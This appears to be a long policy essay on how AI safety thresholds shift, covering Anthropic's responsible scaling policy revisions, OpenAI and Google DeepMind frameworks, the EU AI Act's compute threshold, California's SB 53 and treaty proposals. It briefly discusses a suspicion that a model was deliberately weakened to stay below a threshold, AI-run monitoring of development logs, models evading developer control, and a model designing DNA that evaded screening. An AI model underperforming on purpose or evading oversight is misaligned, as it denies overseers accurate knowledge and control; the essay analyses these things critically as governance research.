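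An older baseline gives the opposite answer. METR measured the speed-up against the period from March 2024 to October 2025, but Epoch AI's index, which covers all developers, had already begun to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. If Anthropic's own progress followed a similar path, its pace in late 2026 would be more than three times its pace before April 2024, and so well over double its pace for most of the 2018–2024 period named in version 3.0. This comparison is rough, because version 3.0 did not name an index and few of today's tests existed in 2018. Still, the same measurements could imply a speed-up of anywhere from 1.6 times to more than 3 times, depending on the baseline.

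### Five days in November

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn, so it had to describe its risks in filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Zinner compares three versions of the relevant passage. On 26 October, the company warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had already occurred and that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. On 10 November, it said it had met the threshold.

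| Date | Document | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's Risk Report | Not met |
| 2 November | Amended share filing | May soon be met, and no current model designated |
| 5 November | METR's review | Plausibly crossed by 15 July |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Second amended share filing | Met, on the basis of expected progress |

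The last two documents appear to contradict each other because they differ in scope. A system card covers a single model, whereas the filing covered the company's direction and based the determination on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

thezvi argues that the system card's estimate of 1.88 could not rule out a doubling, and that Anthropic should have treated Mythos 5.2 as having reached the threshold. He also points out that METR had tested an earlier version of the model that was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released. This is a weakness of checking the threshold release by release. The pace of research depends on the models that a company's own staff use, and by November those were ahead of anything the public could buy.

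The word "expect" lets a company act on a good forecast before a change of pace shows up in a slow-moving index. If a company finishes a new model every four months and wants to see three of them before it trusts a new trend, confirming the trend would take a year. At double the old pace, that year would bring two years' worth of progress.

Forecasts are also much harder for outsiders to check. METR listed forecasts for future models among the evidence it could not publish. The filing did not specify which models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

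### What followed from meeting it

Under version 3.4, meeting the threshold calls for measures that Anthropic plans to take whatever its competitors do, but it doesn't stop training or release. The company plans to complete "moonshot" research projects on protecting its models from the best-equipped attackers. It also plans to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. Other measures include systematic checks of Claude's aims and internal testers who can find more jailbreaks than the outside testers it pays. The security projects were already under way by April, seven months before the determination.

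Meeting the threshold can also make outside review compulsory. If a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and omits information readers would need to judge the risk, Anthropic must show an almost complete version to an independent reviewer, who then publishes an assessment. The policy defines a highly capable model as one that crosses the research threshold. But in November the company based its determination on future models and its overall pace, not on any model it already had. On a literal reading, Anthropic could therefore have met the threshold without having a highly capable model, and would not yet have to seek a review. This may make little difference in practice, since Anthropic had invited METR in voluntarily, but a less willing company could use the gap to avoid review.

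According to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, the 2 November filing said Anthropic was considering a further policy change to preserve human control over the development of its most advanced models. The company did not expect that Claude could safely design its successors without meaningful human oversight.

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced more concrete steps. The company would delay the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It would use the time to improve its security and the model's alignment. After training any model that advances the frontier, it would also wait 14 days before using that model for research aimed at making later models more capable, though it could still use the model for safety and security work during that time.

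Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or can check the new one, and that the company decides for itself which research counts as safety work. It also notes that the October filing already mentioned a delay of more than a month. That filing came two weeks before Anthropic declared the threshold met, so the determination can't have caused the original decision to delay. The 14-day rule is newer and better aimed at the feedback loop, but 14 days is short, about an eighth of the cycle if a company produced a new model every four months.

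### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind draw the line

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has two levels for what it calls AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months.

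The lower level in Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework is AI that has substantially sped up AI progress compared with historical rates. The higher level is AI that can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly the same cost. The table applies all four tests to the made-up lab, assuming its pace in 2024 was also 10 points a year.

| Test | Verdict on the lab | Reason |
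|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Probably crossed | Researchers are three times as productive |
| OpenAI, Critical | Not crossed | The pace would have to reach 50 points a year, and it is 18 |
| Google DeepMind, lower | Arguable | 1.8 times may or may not be "substantially" faster |
| Google DeepMind, higher | Not crossed | AI can't replace the senior researchers |

OpenAI's lower level is close to the productivity-based interpretation that Anthropic ruled out in April, and its upper level, Critical, is far above anything METR measured. Anthropic's threshold lies between them. OpenAI's fixed-date baseline keeps its threshold from shifting, but the speed test for Critical detects acceleration late. A company that waited three months to confirm that its progress was running at five times the old pace would by then have made 15 months' worth of progress.

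Google DeepMind's lower test gives the assessor the most freedom because it doesn't specify a figure or a period. An assessor who compared today's pace with that of 2020 could reach a different conclusion from one who compared it with last year's.

METR's investigation covered only Anthropic, so it can't show which of these levels the other two companies have reached.

### The question of motive

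The timing of several changes looks convenient for Anthropic. The company removed the entry-level test two weeks after admitting it was getting hard to rule out that a model could pass. It dropped the productivity reading within weeks of a survey in which staff said they were four times as productive. Version 3.4, with its second baseline, took effect a week before the date by which METR thinks the company may have crossed the threshold. In August thezvi wrote that he expected AI companies to change a threshold, or find a way around it, if a model crossed it in a way that seemed harmless.

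Other facts suggest that the company was not only trying to avoid triggering its own threshold. It kept the word "expect", which allowed it to declare the threshold met while its own central estimate was 1.88, still below 2. If it had wanted to delay the declaration, it could have cited that estimate and waited. It also let METR look for evidence against its August verdict and publish the result.

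Commercial motives could also explain the November declaration, though not all of them favor making one. Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, so a company has good reason to disclose anything that might later matter. Some investors might also see accelerating research as good news. thezvi finds it plausible that Anthropic deliberately weakened Mythos 5.2 at AI research to keep it under the threshold, but his only evidence is that an earlier version was stronger, and companies change models before release for many reasons.

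*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an account from inside the company, points out that Anthropic had always kept the right to revise its commitments and had said so in the policy. This is a stronger reply to the charge of breaking a binding promise than to the suspicion about timing. Dated internal drafts would be better evidence, because they could show whether the people who wrote the July wording had already seen figures close to 1.97, and whether anyone had proposed the second baseline before the pace began to rise.

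## Do legal thresholds hold still better than company ones?

Anthropic reworded its threshold for automated AI research three times between February and July 2026. Laws change more slowly. The main threshold in the European Union's AI Act, 10²⁵ operations of training compute, dates from 2023. But the level of danger that a legal threshold represents can change even if its text stays the same. A fixed amount of compute produces more capable models as training methods improve, and a definition that refers to the most advanced models shifts as those models advance.

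### Counting operations

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model. A common rule of thumb is six operations for every weight in the model and every token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. A model with 100 billion weights, trained on 17 trillion tokens, would take 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³ operations, or about 10²⁵.

Under *Article 51* of the AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if it took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. The model then counts as posing "systemic risk", and its developer has to test it for dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to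 them and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, and counts both the original training run and later fine-tuning. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million have to publish a safety framework.

A developer can calculate its training compute without recruiting novices for trials or trying to draw out a model's full capabilities, and it usually knows the figure before training ends. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* says developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the EU's threshold or learning that they will. Outsiders find the figure harder to check. *Training compute thresholds*, a study for the Commission, discusses the difficulty of estimating compute for complex model designs and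 the need for standard methods. Small errors hardly matter for the largest models, though. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, 50 times the EU's threshold.

The bigger weakness is that training compute doesn't measure what a model can do. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call it an "imperfect proxy" for capabilities. They use a lower threshold, 10²³ operations, to help decide whether a model is general-purpose, but with exceptions. For example, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations that can only transcribe speech doesn't count.

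### Why the same number buys more each year

Researchers express progress in training methods as effective compute, which is actual compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since some starting date. Suppose better algorithms and data halve the compute needed for a given ability each year. After three years, a developer who stays just under a fixed legal limit will have eight times as much effective compute, and could train a model that would have needed about eight times the limit when lawmakers set it.

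The real rate may be much faster. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 essay that gives its author's own view, puts the gain at around tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that it lies between 2 and 50. An older study of the first stage of training, Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. At the high end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the cheapest model to reach each level of ability. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence.)

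| Estimate | Gain per year | Gain after three years | Compute then needed to match a model that takes 10²⁵ today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving every year (example) | 2 | 8 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Epoch AI, halving every eight months | 2.8 | 23 | 4.4 × 10²³ |
| Epoch AI, 2026 best guess | 10 | 1,000 | 10²² |
| MIRI | About 60 | About 200,000 | 5 × 10¹⁹ |

If the tenfold estimate held for three years, a developer could then match a model trained today with 10²⁵ FLOP while using too little compute to meet the Commission's indicator for general-purpose models.

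That calculation probably exaggerates the drift for small models. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested the innovations behind an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023 in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. At small scales, those innovations accounted for less than a hundredfold gain. Much of the rest came from methods that help more as training runs get bigger. In one of their comparisons, which the Epoch AI essay describes, a modern design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Developers working well below the threshold may therefore see a much smaller gain than the one measured on the largest models.

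Better data can help small models more directly through distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities and used 3 per cent of the compute. At that ratio, a distilled copy of a model trained with 10²⁶ operations might need only 3 × 10²⁴, which is below both the EU's and California's thresholds. New York's legislators anticipated this, and the version of the RAISE Act they passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million.

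Training compute also leaves out what happens when people use a model. Repeated attempts can greatly raise a model's chance of solving a problem without adding to its training compute. Longer reasoning, better tools and teams of copies working together don't add to it either. Lawmakers could also count operations at run time, but that total would depend on each user, so a developer would not know it at release.

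### How many models cross each line

Models that stay below a fixed compute threshold can still become more capable, while growing budgets push more models over it. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If efficiency also grew tenfold a year, effective compute would grow fiftyfold a year, but a regulator who counted operations would see only the fivefold growth.

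Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will cross various compute thresholds. They projected the world's total AI compute, assumed that 30 to 40 per cent of it would go into training released models, and divided that share among models of different sizes based on the pattern from 2017 to 2023. They ran the simulation 1,000 times. They took their 10²⁶ threshold from a US export rule, but California's threshold is the same number.

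They also modelled "frontier-connected" thresholds, which rise with the largest training run so far. One version covers every model whose training run was at least a tenth that size. The table's yearly figures for fixed thresholds are differences between their median totals.

| Line | New models in 2026 | New models in 2028 | Total by the end of 2028 (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁵ | 32 | 48 | 165 (103–306) |
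| Above 10²⁶ | 17 | 34 | 81 (45–148) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run | 15 | 15 | Not forecast |

When Kumar and Manning applied their method to 2020–2023, every actual count fell within its 90 per cent interval. Some intervals were very wide, such as 36 to 128 for models above 10²³ operations in 2023, when the actual count was 54. The medians are probably too low because the database covers only notable models, but some of the models counted will never go on sale in Europe.

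A regulator with a fixed staff would find the frontier-connected line much easier to manage, because it stops covering models as the largest training run grows, even if those models have not changed. Suppose the largest run takes 5 × 10²⁶ operations and the line is at 5 × 10²⁵. If the largest run grows fivefold in a year, the line moves to 2.5 × 10²⁶. A new model trained with 10²⁶ operations would need extra checks this year, but an identical one released next year would not.

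### Leaders and dangers

A relative threshold is useful for identifying the leading developers, who are likely to encounter new dangers first and can usually afford to look for them. An absolute threshold is suited to marking a level of danger, because a model that can guide a novice through making a weapon can still do so after ten better models have come out.

The EU's underlying definition is relative. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the official text of the Act's definitions, describes high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". Read strictly, this might cover only the most advanced model. If the best model scored 100 on some index and its closest rival scored 98, the rival would not match it. The 10²⁵ presumption avoids this problem by covering both.

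The definition of systemic risk has a different problem, because it covers only risks "specific to" high-impact capabilities. Suppose the best models of 2026 can help with a certain weapon, and by 2028 dozens of cheap models can too. The danger would have grown, but it would no longer be specific to the most advanced models. The Commission can designate other models as posing systemic risk, using criteria such as their number of users, but only if their capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

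The Commission accepts that which models it classifies as posing systemic risk may change over time, partly because society may adapt. This is reasonable for a hacking technique that software companies have since blocked, but much less so for a biological weapon, because defences against it may take years to develop or may never be developed.

Choosing a reference model would be one way to keep the relative wording while stopping the threshold from shifting. A study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, prepared for the Commission, proposes combining a model's benchmark scores into one measure and comparing it with the score of a reference model chosen by the regulator. The threshold would be absolute if the regulator kept the same reference model for ten years, but relative if it switched to the newest model each spring. The suggested benchmarks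 include a successor to MMLU and other general tests, so they would need replacing as models reached the top scores, and none of them directly measures a dangerous ability.

### Should the EU's number go up or down?

Article 51 obliges the Commission to amend its thresholds when necessary "to reflect the state of the art", and gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of what might make this necessary. Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute, so a threshold meant to mark danger should go down. More efficient hardware lets developers afford larger training runs, so a threshold meant to identify the leaders should go up. The same few years of progress can therefore justify opposite changes, depending on what the threshold is for.

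Political pressure has mostly been to raise the threshold. In July 2025 the news service MLex reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, and that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. The Commission planned to present its ideas to member states that September. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission still had not committed to an update by the following April. Bertuzzi expected tens of models to exceed the threshold within months. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains that companies got extra time only for high-risk applications, such as AI built into regulated products, and that the duties for general-purpose models continued.

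The delay has had a protective side effect, because while the threshold stays at 10²⁵, a large model is still presumed to pose systemic risk even after better ones overtake it. Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ would end that presumption for some models without making any of them safer. But if it stays at 10²⁵, officials with more than a hundred models to supervise may examine each one less closely.

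### Defining the harm

SB 53 combines its compute threshold with a definition of catastrophic risk that does not depend on how advanced a model is. The definition covers foreseeable and material risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

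The legal threshold of $1 billion is far lower than OpenAI's threshold for severe harm, and it changes little over time. With inflation at 3 per cent, $1 billion would be worth about $740 million in today's money after ten years, so the definition would cover slightly smaller harms.

California's legislators also addressed the baseline. Their definition excludes risks from information that is already public in much the same form, but only if the public source is something other than a foundation model (a large model trained for many uses, such as those behind chatbots). A company therefore can't excuse its model by pointing to a rival's, which Microsoft's wording would allow. The baseline could still rise, because if somebody posts a model's dangerous instructions on a website, the website might count as an independent source for the next model.

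New York's RAISE Act originally set its threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The governor signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law.

A definition of harm is hard to use as a trigger because nobody can know before a model's release how many deaths it will cause. Somebody has to judge what harm is foreseeable and what counts as expert-level help. SB 53 leaves most of that judgement to the developers, who choose their own capability thresholds and assess their own models. The statute doesn't list automated AI research among its three routes to catastrophe. Anthropic could have made all of its 2026 changes to its automated AI research threshold under SB 53, provided it published any material change within 30 days and gave a justification.

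Developers must follow the frameworks they publish or face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. This makes it harder to ignore a threshold quietly, but it may also encourage vague ones, since a company is less likely to break a promise to act on "significant" uplift than a promise to act when 6 in 100 novices succeed. From 2027, California requires an official review of its main definitions every year, which could update the compute threshold but would not make companies' own thresholds more precise.

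### The proposals in Congress

Federal legislation could replace these state laws. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to take part in a government testing programme before deployment. It uses the same threshold as SB 53, so it would drift in the same way.

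Members of the House also have a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, and companies have made proposals too. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, examined the blueprint that OpenAI published in June 2026. Under the blueprint, federal law would adopt much of the approach taken by California, New York and Illinois, and would override the states. A federal centre would evaluate frontier models before release, but it could not block them, and a developer could release its model if the centre missed its deadline.

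The think tank found that the blueprint never defines "severe risk", although its rules on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability all depend on the term. No agreed methods exist for measuring whether AI is improving itself or escaping control. The federal centre would develop them later, together with the companies it was supposed to measure. If Congress overrode state laws first, state rules already in force could disappear before the federal ones worked. Companies would also have a say in where the threshold was set after they knew what their models could do.

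Eight days later, Anthropic instead proposed a testing regime modelled on aviation, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of any model that failed the tests. That would change who decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, but it would do little to stop the threshold from shifting unless the government also fixed the tests and passing marks in advance.

### Treaties and falling limits

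Some campaigners want compute limits that fall as algorithms improve. A 2023 open letter calling for an AI safety treaty proposed a worldwide limit on training compute, with a procedure for lowering it over time. *Keep the Future Human* proposes limits on both training compute and how fast a system may run. The speed limit would also restrict some capabilities that people add after training.

The most detailed recent draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI. It proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴. Many existing models would exceed the upper limit, including DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B, which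 took about 5 × 10²⁴. The coalition could change the limits later.

The compute thresholds would have to fall as fast as training efficiency rose to keep effective compute constant. If efficiency doubled each year, a ban that started at 10²⁴ operations would need to start at about 1.3 × 10²³ after three years, or at 10²¹ if efficiency grew tenfold each year.

Inspectors could not enforce a limit that low under the draft's own rules on hardware, which allow up to 16 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored buildings. At half their usual peak speed, 16 H100s perform about 8 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. They would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ operations, which is too slow to undermine the ban at first, but they could reach 10²³ in about five months and 10²¹ in less than two days.

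Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research into better training methods as well as the size of training runs. If the research restrictions worked, the size limits would hardly need lowering. But inspectors can find a building full of chips much more easily than an idea for a better algorithm, and they would have to judge which research counts as dangerous without a numerical threshold.

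## When is it right to change a threshold?

Even people who want strict limits on AI want some of them to change. Some treaty proposals, for example, would lower their compute limits over time. A company's own thresholds are harder to change fairly, because the people best placed to notice that a threshold is too high or too low usually work for the company that has to obey it, and they may notice only when a model is about to cross it.

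### The case for revision

The first thresholds were guesses about abilities that no model yet had. Anthropic says it chose self-replication as its 2023 threshold so that it would have one in place while it learned more about the threats. If the company had kept that threshold after changing its mind, its security staff might have spent their time on models that posed little danger.

Testing schedules can be misjudged too. Anthropic's first policy required it to repeat its evaluations roughly every three months. It once finished three days late because staff were improving their methods, which broke the rule but produced better tests. The company concluded that the schedule favored frequent testing over careful testing, and extended the interval to six months.

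A bad threshold also makes later warnings less credible. If a company announced that five thresholds had been crossed and four of the crossings proved harmless, officials would have good reason to hesitate before acting on the sixth.

Expensive consequences can even distort a company's decision about whether a threshold has been crossed. According to GovAI, Anthropic argued that its old policy gave it a reason not to declare a higher threshold crossed, because doing so would have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause. Nine months after dropping the pause requirement, Anthropic declared that it had met the research threshold. This fits the argument but is weak support for it, because Anthropic also had to disclose its risks to investors.

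### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

One of Anthropic's three main reasons for the February 2026 rewrite was the "zone of ambiguity" near its thresholds, where tests could not show whether a model was safe or dangerous. The company had supported a long laboratory trial of whether its models helped with biological work. The results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

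Another reason was politics. Policymakers had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and arguments about safety had gained little ground in the US federal government.

The remaining reason was that a single company might be unable to provide the safeguards required at the highest levels. The research organisation RAND describes its top security standard, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its higher levels to be easy to meet, but decided this would defeat the purpose of the policy. Instead, it restructured the policy before its models reached those levels.

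The biggest loss was the commitment to pause. Anthropic had described its policy as a public promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It removed that language, arguing that a careful company that stopped alone would fall behind. It kept its existing ASL-3 protections, but turned protection against model theft by states into a recommendation for the whole industry. In return, it promised regular Risk Reports and a public list of safety goals that it does not treat as binding.

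GovAI at first reacted negatively to the rewrite but came to see it as the best of three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, or kept it on paper and later used an exception to avoid it. GovAI preferred that the company openly admit it would not pause alone, though it feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

Anthropic had other options. GovAI itself suggests that the company could have promised a minimum number of safety staff, or required its board to approve any model above a certain level of ability. Neither commitment depends on what rivals do, so the collective action problem doesn't explain why Anthropic didn't adopt them.

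### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Anthropic's promise to pause was always conditional. GovAI traces an exception for competitors' behaviour to a footnote in Anthropic's first policy. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later adopted their own exceptions.

| Policy | Condition | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | An extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer close to causing a global catastrophe | It might loosen its restrictions |
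| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | It might lower its safeguards, and would urge the US government to act |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | It may adjust its requirements |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Its model adds little risk compared with rivals' models | It may count this in favour of deployment |
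| Anthropic, since February 2026 | It has a clear lead, or all rivals with similar models have strong safeguards | It will strengthen its safeguards, delaying models if necessary |

OpenAI attached conditions to its exception. It would first confirm that the danger in the world had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

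That last condition allows a large drop in protection. Suppose OpenAI blocks 99 per cent of dangerous requests and a rival blocks 50 per cent. OpenAI could fall to 60 per cent and still be more protective than its rival, although 40 times as many dangerous requests would get through. The check on overall risk might prevent this, but OpenAI would carry out that check itself. The public announcement is more reliable protection because outsiders would at least know that the requirements had changed.

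Under Anthropic's 2026 version, the company starts with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if it finds that it is well ahead or that rivals are careful. Previously it started with strong safeguards and could lower them if it found that rivals were careless. Uncertainty about rivals therefore now favours weaker safeguards instead of stronger ones, and Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

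These commitments also apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross its threshold for automated AI research. So each time Anthropic has reworded that threshold, it has also changed when it must consider its rivals' safeguards.

Anthropic's commitments to delay don't cover a close race against a competitor with weak safeguards, which thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, considers the most likely situation. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but that leaves the decision entirely to the company when it would have the most to lose by stopping.

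### The case for holding the line

A promise to add safeguards when a model crosses a threshold changes what a company does only if the company would rather not add them. Suppose a company's models cross ten thresholds, and in seven cases its staff would have added safeguards anyway. The promise matters only in the other three, where the staff think the threshold is misplaced. If they can revise a threshold whenever they think it is misplaced, the promise has no effect.

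thezvi therefore wants companies to honour thresholds even when they believe a particular crossing shouldn't count. People in a hurry to release a model will find reasons why it doesn't, and some of the reasons will sound good. For thezvi, the main purpose of Anthropic's old safety levels was to tie the company's hands, or at least to make it admit that it had broken its word. The new policy relies heavily on the company making a "strong argument" that its models are safe, and for now the company also decides whether the argument is strong.

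In 2025, Anthropic narrowed the range of model thieves its ASL-3 safeguards had to stop, in the same month that it switched them on. Its security rules had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but now they excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the weapons threat came mainly from large numbers of people using a jailbreak, and that few employees were capable of stealing a model. This is plausible, but outsiders couldn't tell whether the company had learned something about the threat or had found the original standard too hard to meet in time.

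*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study by the AI risk management organisation SaferAI, found that other companies had changed their frameworks without explanation. While the study was under way, xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several commitments and dropped a promise to have its safeguards tested externally. Google DeepMind had given a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example of substantially faster AI research, but replaced that example with a reference to "historical rates". SaferAI contrasted these changes with Anthropic's February rewrite, which came with a long public explanation.

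SaferAI also scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent, and Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, for the policy it had before the rewrite. A framework combining the best commitment any company had made on each criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so stronger promises were possible. The scores cover written commitments, and a company's practice may be better or worse.

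Every company scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would accept. Without such a definition, outsiders can compare the old and new wording of a threshold but can't tell how much extra risk the new one allows.

Explaining a change also doesn't give people back the years they spent relying on the old commitment. thezvi argues that the February rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. An engineer might have joined Anthropic because of the pause commitment, or an official might have thought a law was less urgent because of it.

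### Learning or evasion?

The two cases overlap. thezvi accepts that companies must sometimes loosen their rules, because if they never could, they would never write strict ones. But thezvi wants a much higher standard of evidence for loosening a rule when a model is about to trigger it. The following example, with invented numbers, shows why the timing matters.

In a hypothetical company, a threshold is equally likely to be right or wrong. Staff reject a wrong threshold 90 per cent of the time, whether or not a release depends on the decision. They reject a right one 5 per cent of the time when no release depends on the decision, and 30 per cent of the time when the release of a finished model does. The chance that a rejected threshold was right is therefore about 5 per cent (0.05/0.95) with no release pending and 25 per cent (0.3/1.2) with one pending.

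Suppose wrongly dropping the threshold would do nine times as much damage as wrongly keeping it. The company should then drop it only if there is less than a 10 per cent chance that the threshold is right. The same argument from the same staff would justify the change in the first case but not in the second.

Timing is one of five things that help to separate learning from evasion:

- **Did the company decide before it knew the result?** A change made well before any model comes near the threshold can't be an excuse for a particular release.
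- **Do its changes run in both directions?** A company that is learning should sometimes find that a threshold was too lenient. If mistakes were equally common both ways, five loosenings in a row would happen by chance only about 3 per cent of the time (0.5⁵).
- **Who approved the change?** Approval means more from people who gain nothing from the release and could have refused.
- **Did the company publish the verdict under the old wording too?** If a model crosses the old threshold but not the new one, outsiders need to know.
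- **Did safeguards still rise?** Changing a threshold matters less if the models that would have crossed it get the stronger protection anyway.

A bad answer to one question doesn't prove evasion. For example, staff may find a real flaw in a threshold the first time a model comes close to it, because that is when they examine it most carefully. They could then apply the old threshold to that model and the new one to the next model.

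### The weapons threshold of May 2026

Anthropic's revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons took effect on 26 May 2026. Two days later, the company's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 showed the old and new wordings side by side.

| Part | Old wording | New wording | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help | Significantly helps a team | Stands in for a scarce, world-leading specialist | Harder to cross |
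| Task | Create or obtain a weapon, and deploy it | Everything from design to dissemination | Probably harder |
| Team | For example, moderately resourced and backed by experts | Well resourced, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Unclear |
| Harm | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Easier |
| Baseline | None stated | For example, the best AI models of 2023 | Easier, if assessors would otherwise have used newer models |

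Some of the changes tighten the threshold and others loosen it, which counts in Anthropic's favour. Lowering the level of harm tightens it, since a weapon as deadly as COVID-19 would not have met the old wording. But requiring specialist-level help could easily loosen it by more.

In thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, the main objection is that a lack of top specialists is only one of many barriers. A well-funded state might succeed with second-tier virologists. If a project has five steps, each with a 30 per cent chance of success, the whole project has a 0.24 per cent chance. A model that raised each step to 60 per cent would raise the overall chance to 7.8 per cent, about 32 times as high, without matching a world-leading specialist at anything. This would surely be significant help under the old wording, but assessors using the new wording could conclude that the model had not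 crossed the threshold.

Anthropic judged that Opus 4.8 would give little help to people unable to develop such weapons, but was unsure how much the model might speed up people who already had the expertise.

Anthropic probably didn't reword the threshold in order to release Opus 4.8, though the timing looks suspicious. It had already judged Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model overall, to be below the old threshold, so it didn't need new wording to release a weaker one. The change mattered more for later models, and by mid-July the company was using one more capable than Mythos Preview.

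Anthropic did not publish a separate verdict on Opus 4.8 under the old wording. It wrote that its past arguments that models had not crossed the old threshold would also show that they had not crossed the new one. This would be expected if the new threshold is harder to reach, and it leaves open whether a future model could cross the old threshold but not the new one. The forum post *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* makes the same point about Opus 4.8 itself.

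The comparison with Mythos Preview fills most of that gap, but Opus 4.8 did better on two of the automated biological tests. In one, graders recorded that Opus 4.8 had designed DNA that evaded safety screening for seven of ten pathogens, against none for Mythos Preview. Anthropic blamed the difference on a grading script that had wrongly penalised Mythos Preview. In the other test, predicting how RNA sequences would behave, Opus 4.8 also beat the 90th percentile of human participants. Anthropic ran no new trials with human experts or novices because it considered Opus 4.8 the weaker model overall.

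Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the company's board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. If the company justifies a release largely by its low marginal risk, the board and the Trust must both approve it. Changing a threshold therefore requires less agreement than releasing a model on those grounds.

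The revision did not change the safeguards attached to the threshold. Anthropic still promises, as it did in February, to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses of its models, and to give policymakers recommendations for detecting the most worrying threats early. Opus 4.8 already had ASL-3 protections because of the separate threshold for known weapons, so crossing this threshold later would delay only the wider coverage and the recommendations.

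The revision looks more like an attempt to describe a threat precisely than an attempt to avoid an unwelcome result. Anthropic's description of it is harder to defend. The company called it a "clarification" in the system card but wrote in the policy's changelog that it "revises" the threshold. The revision might change which models cross the threshold, which a clarification should not do.

### What each mistake costs

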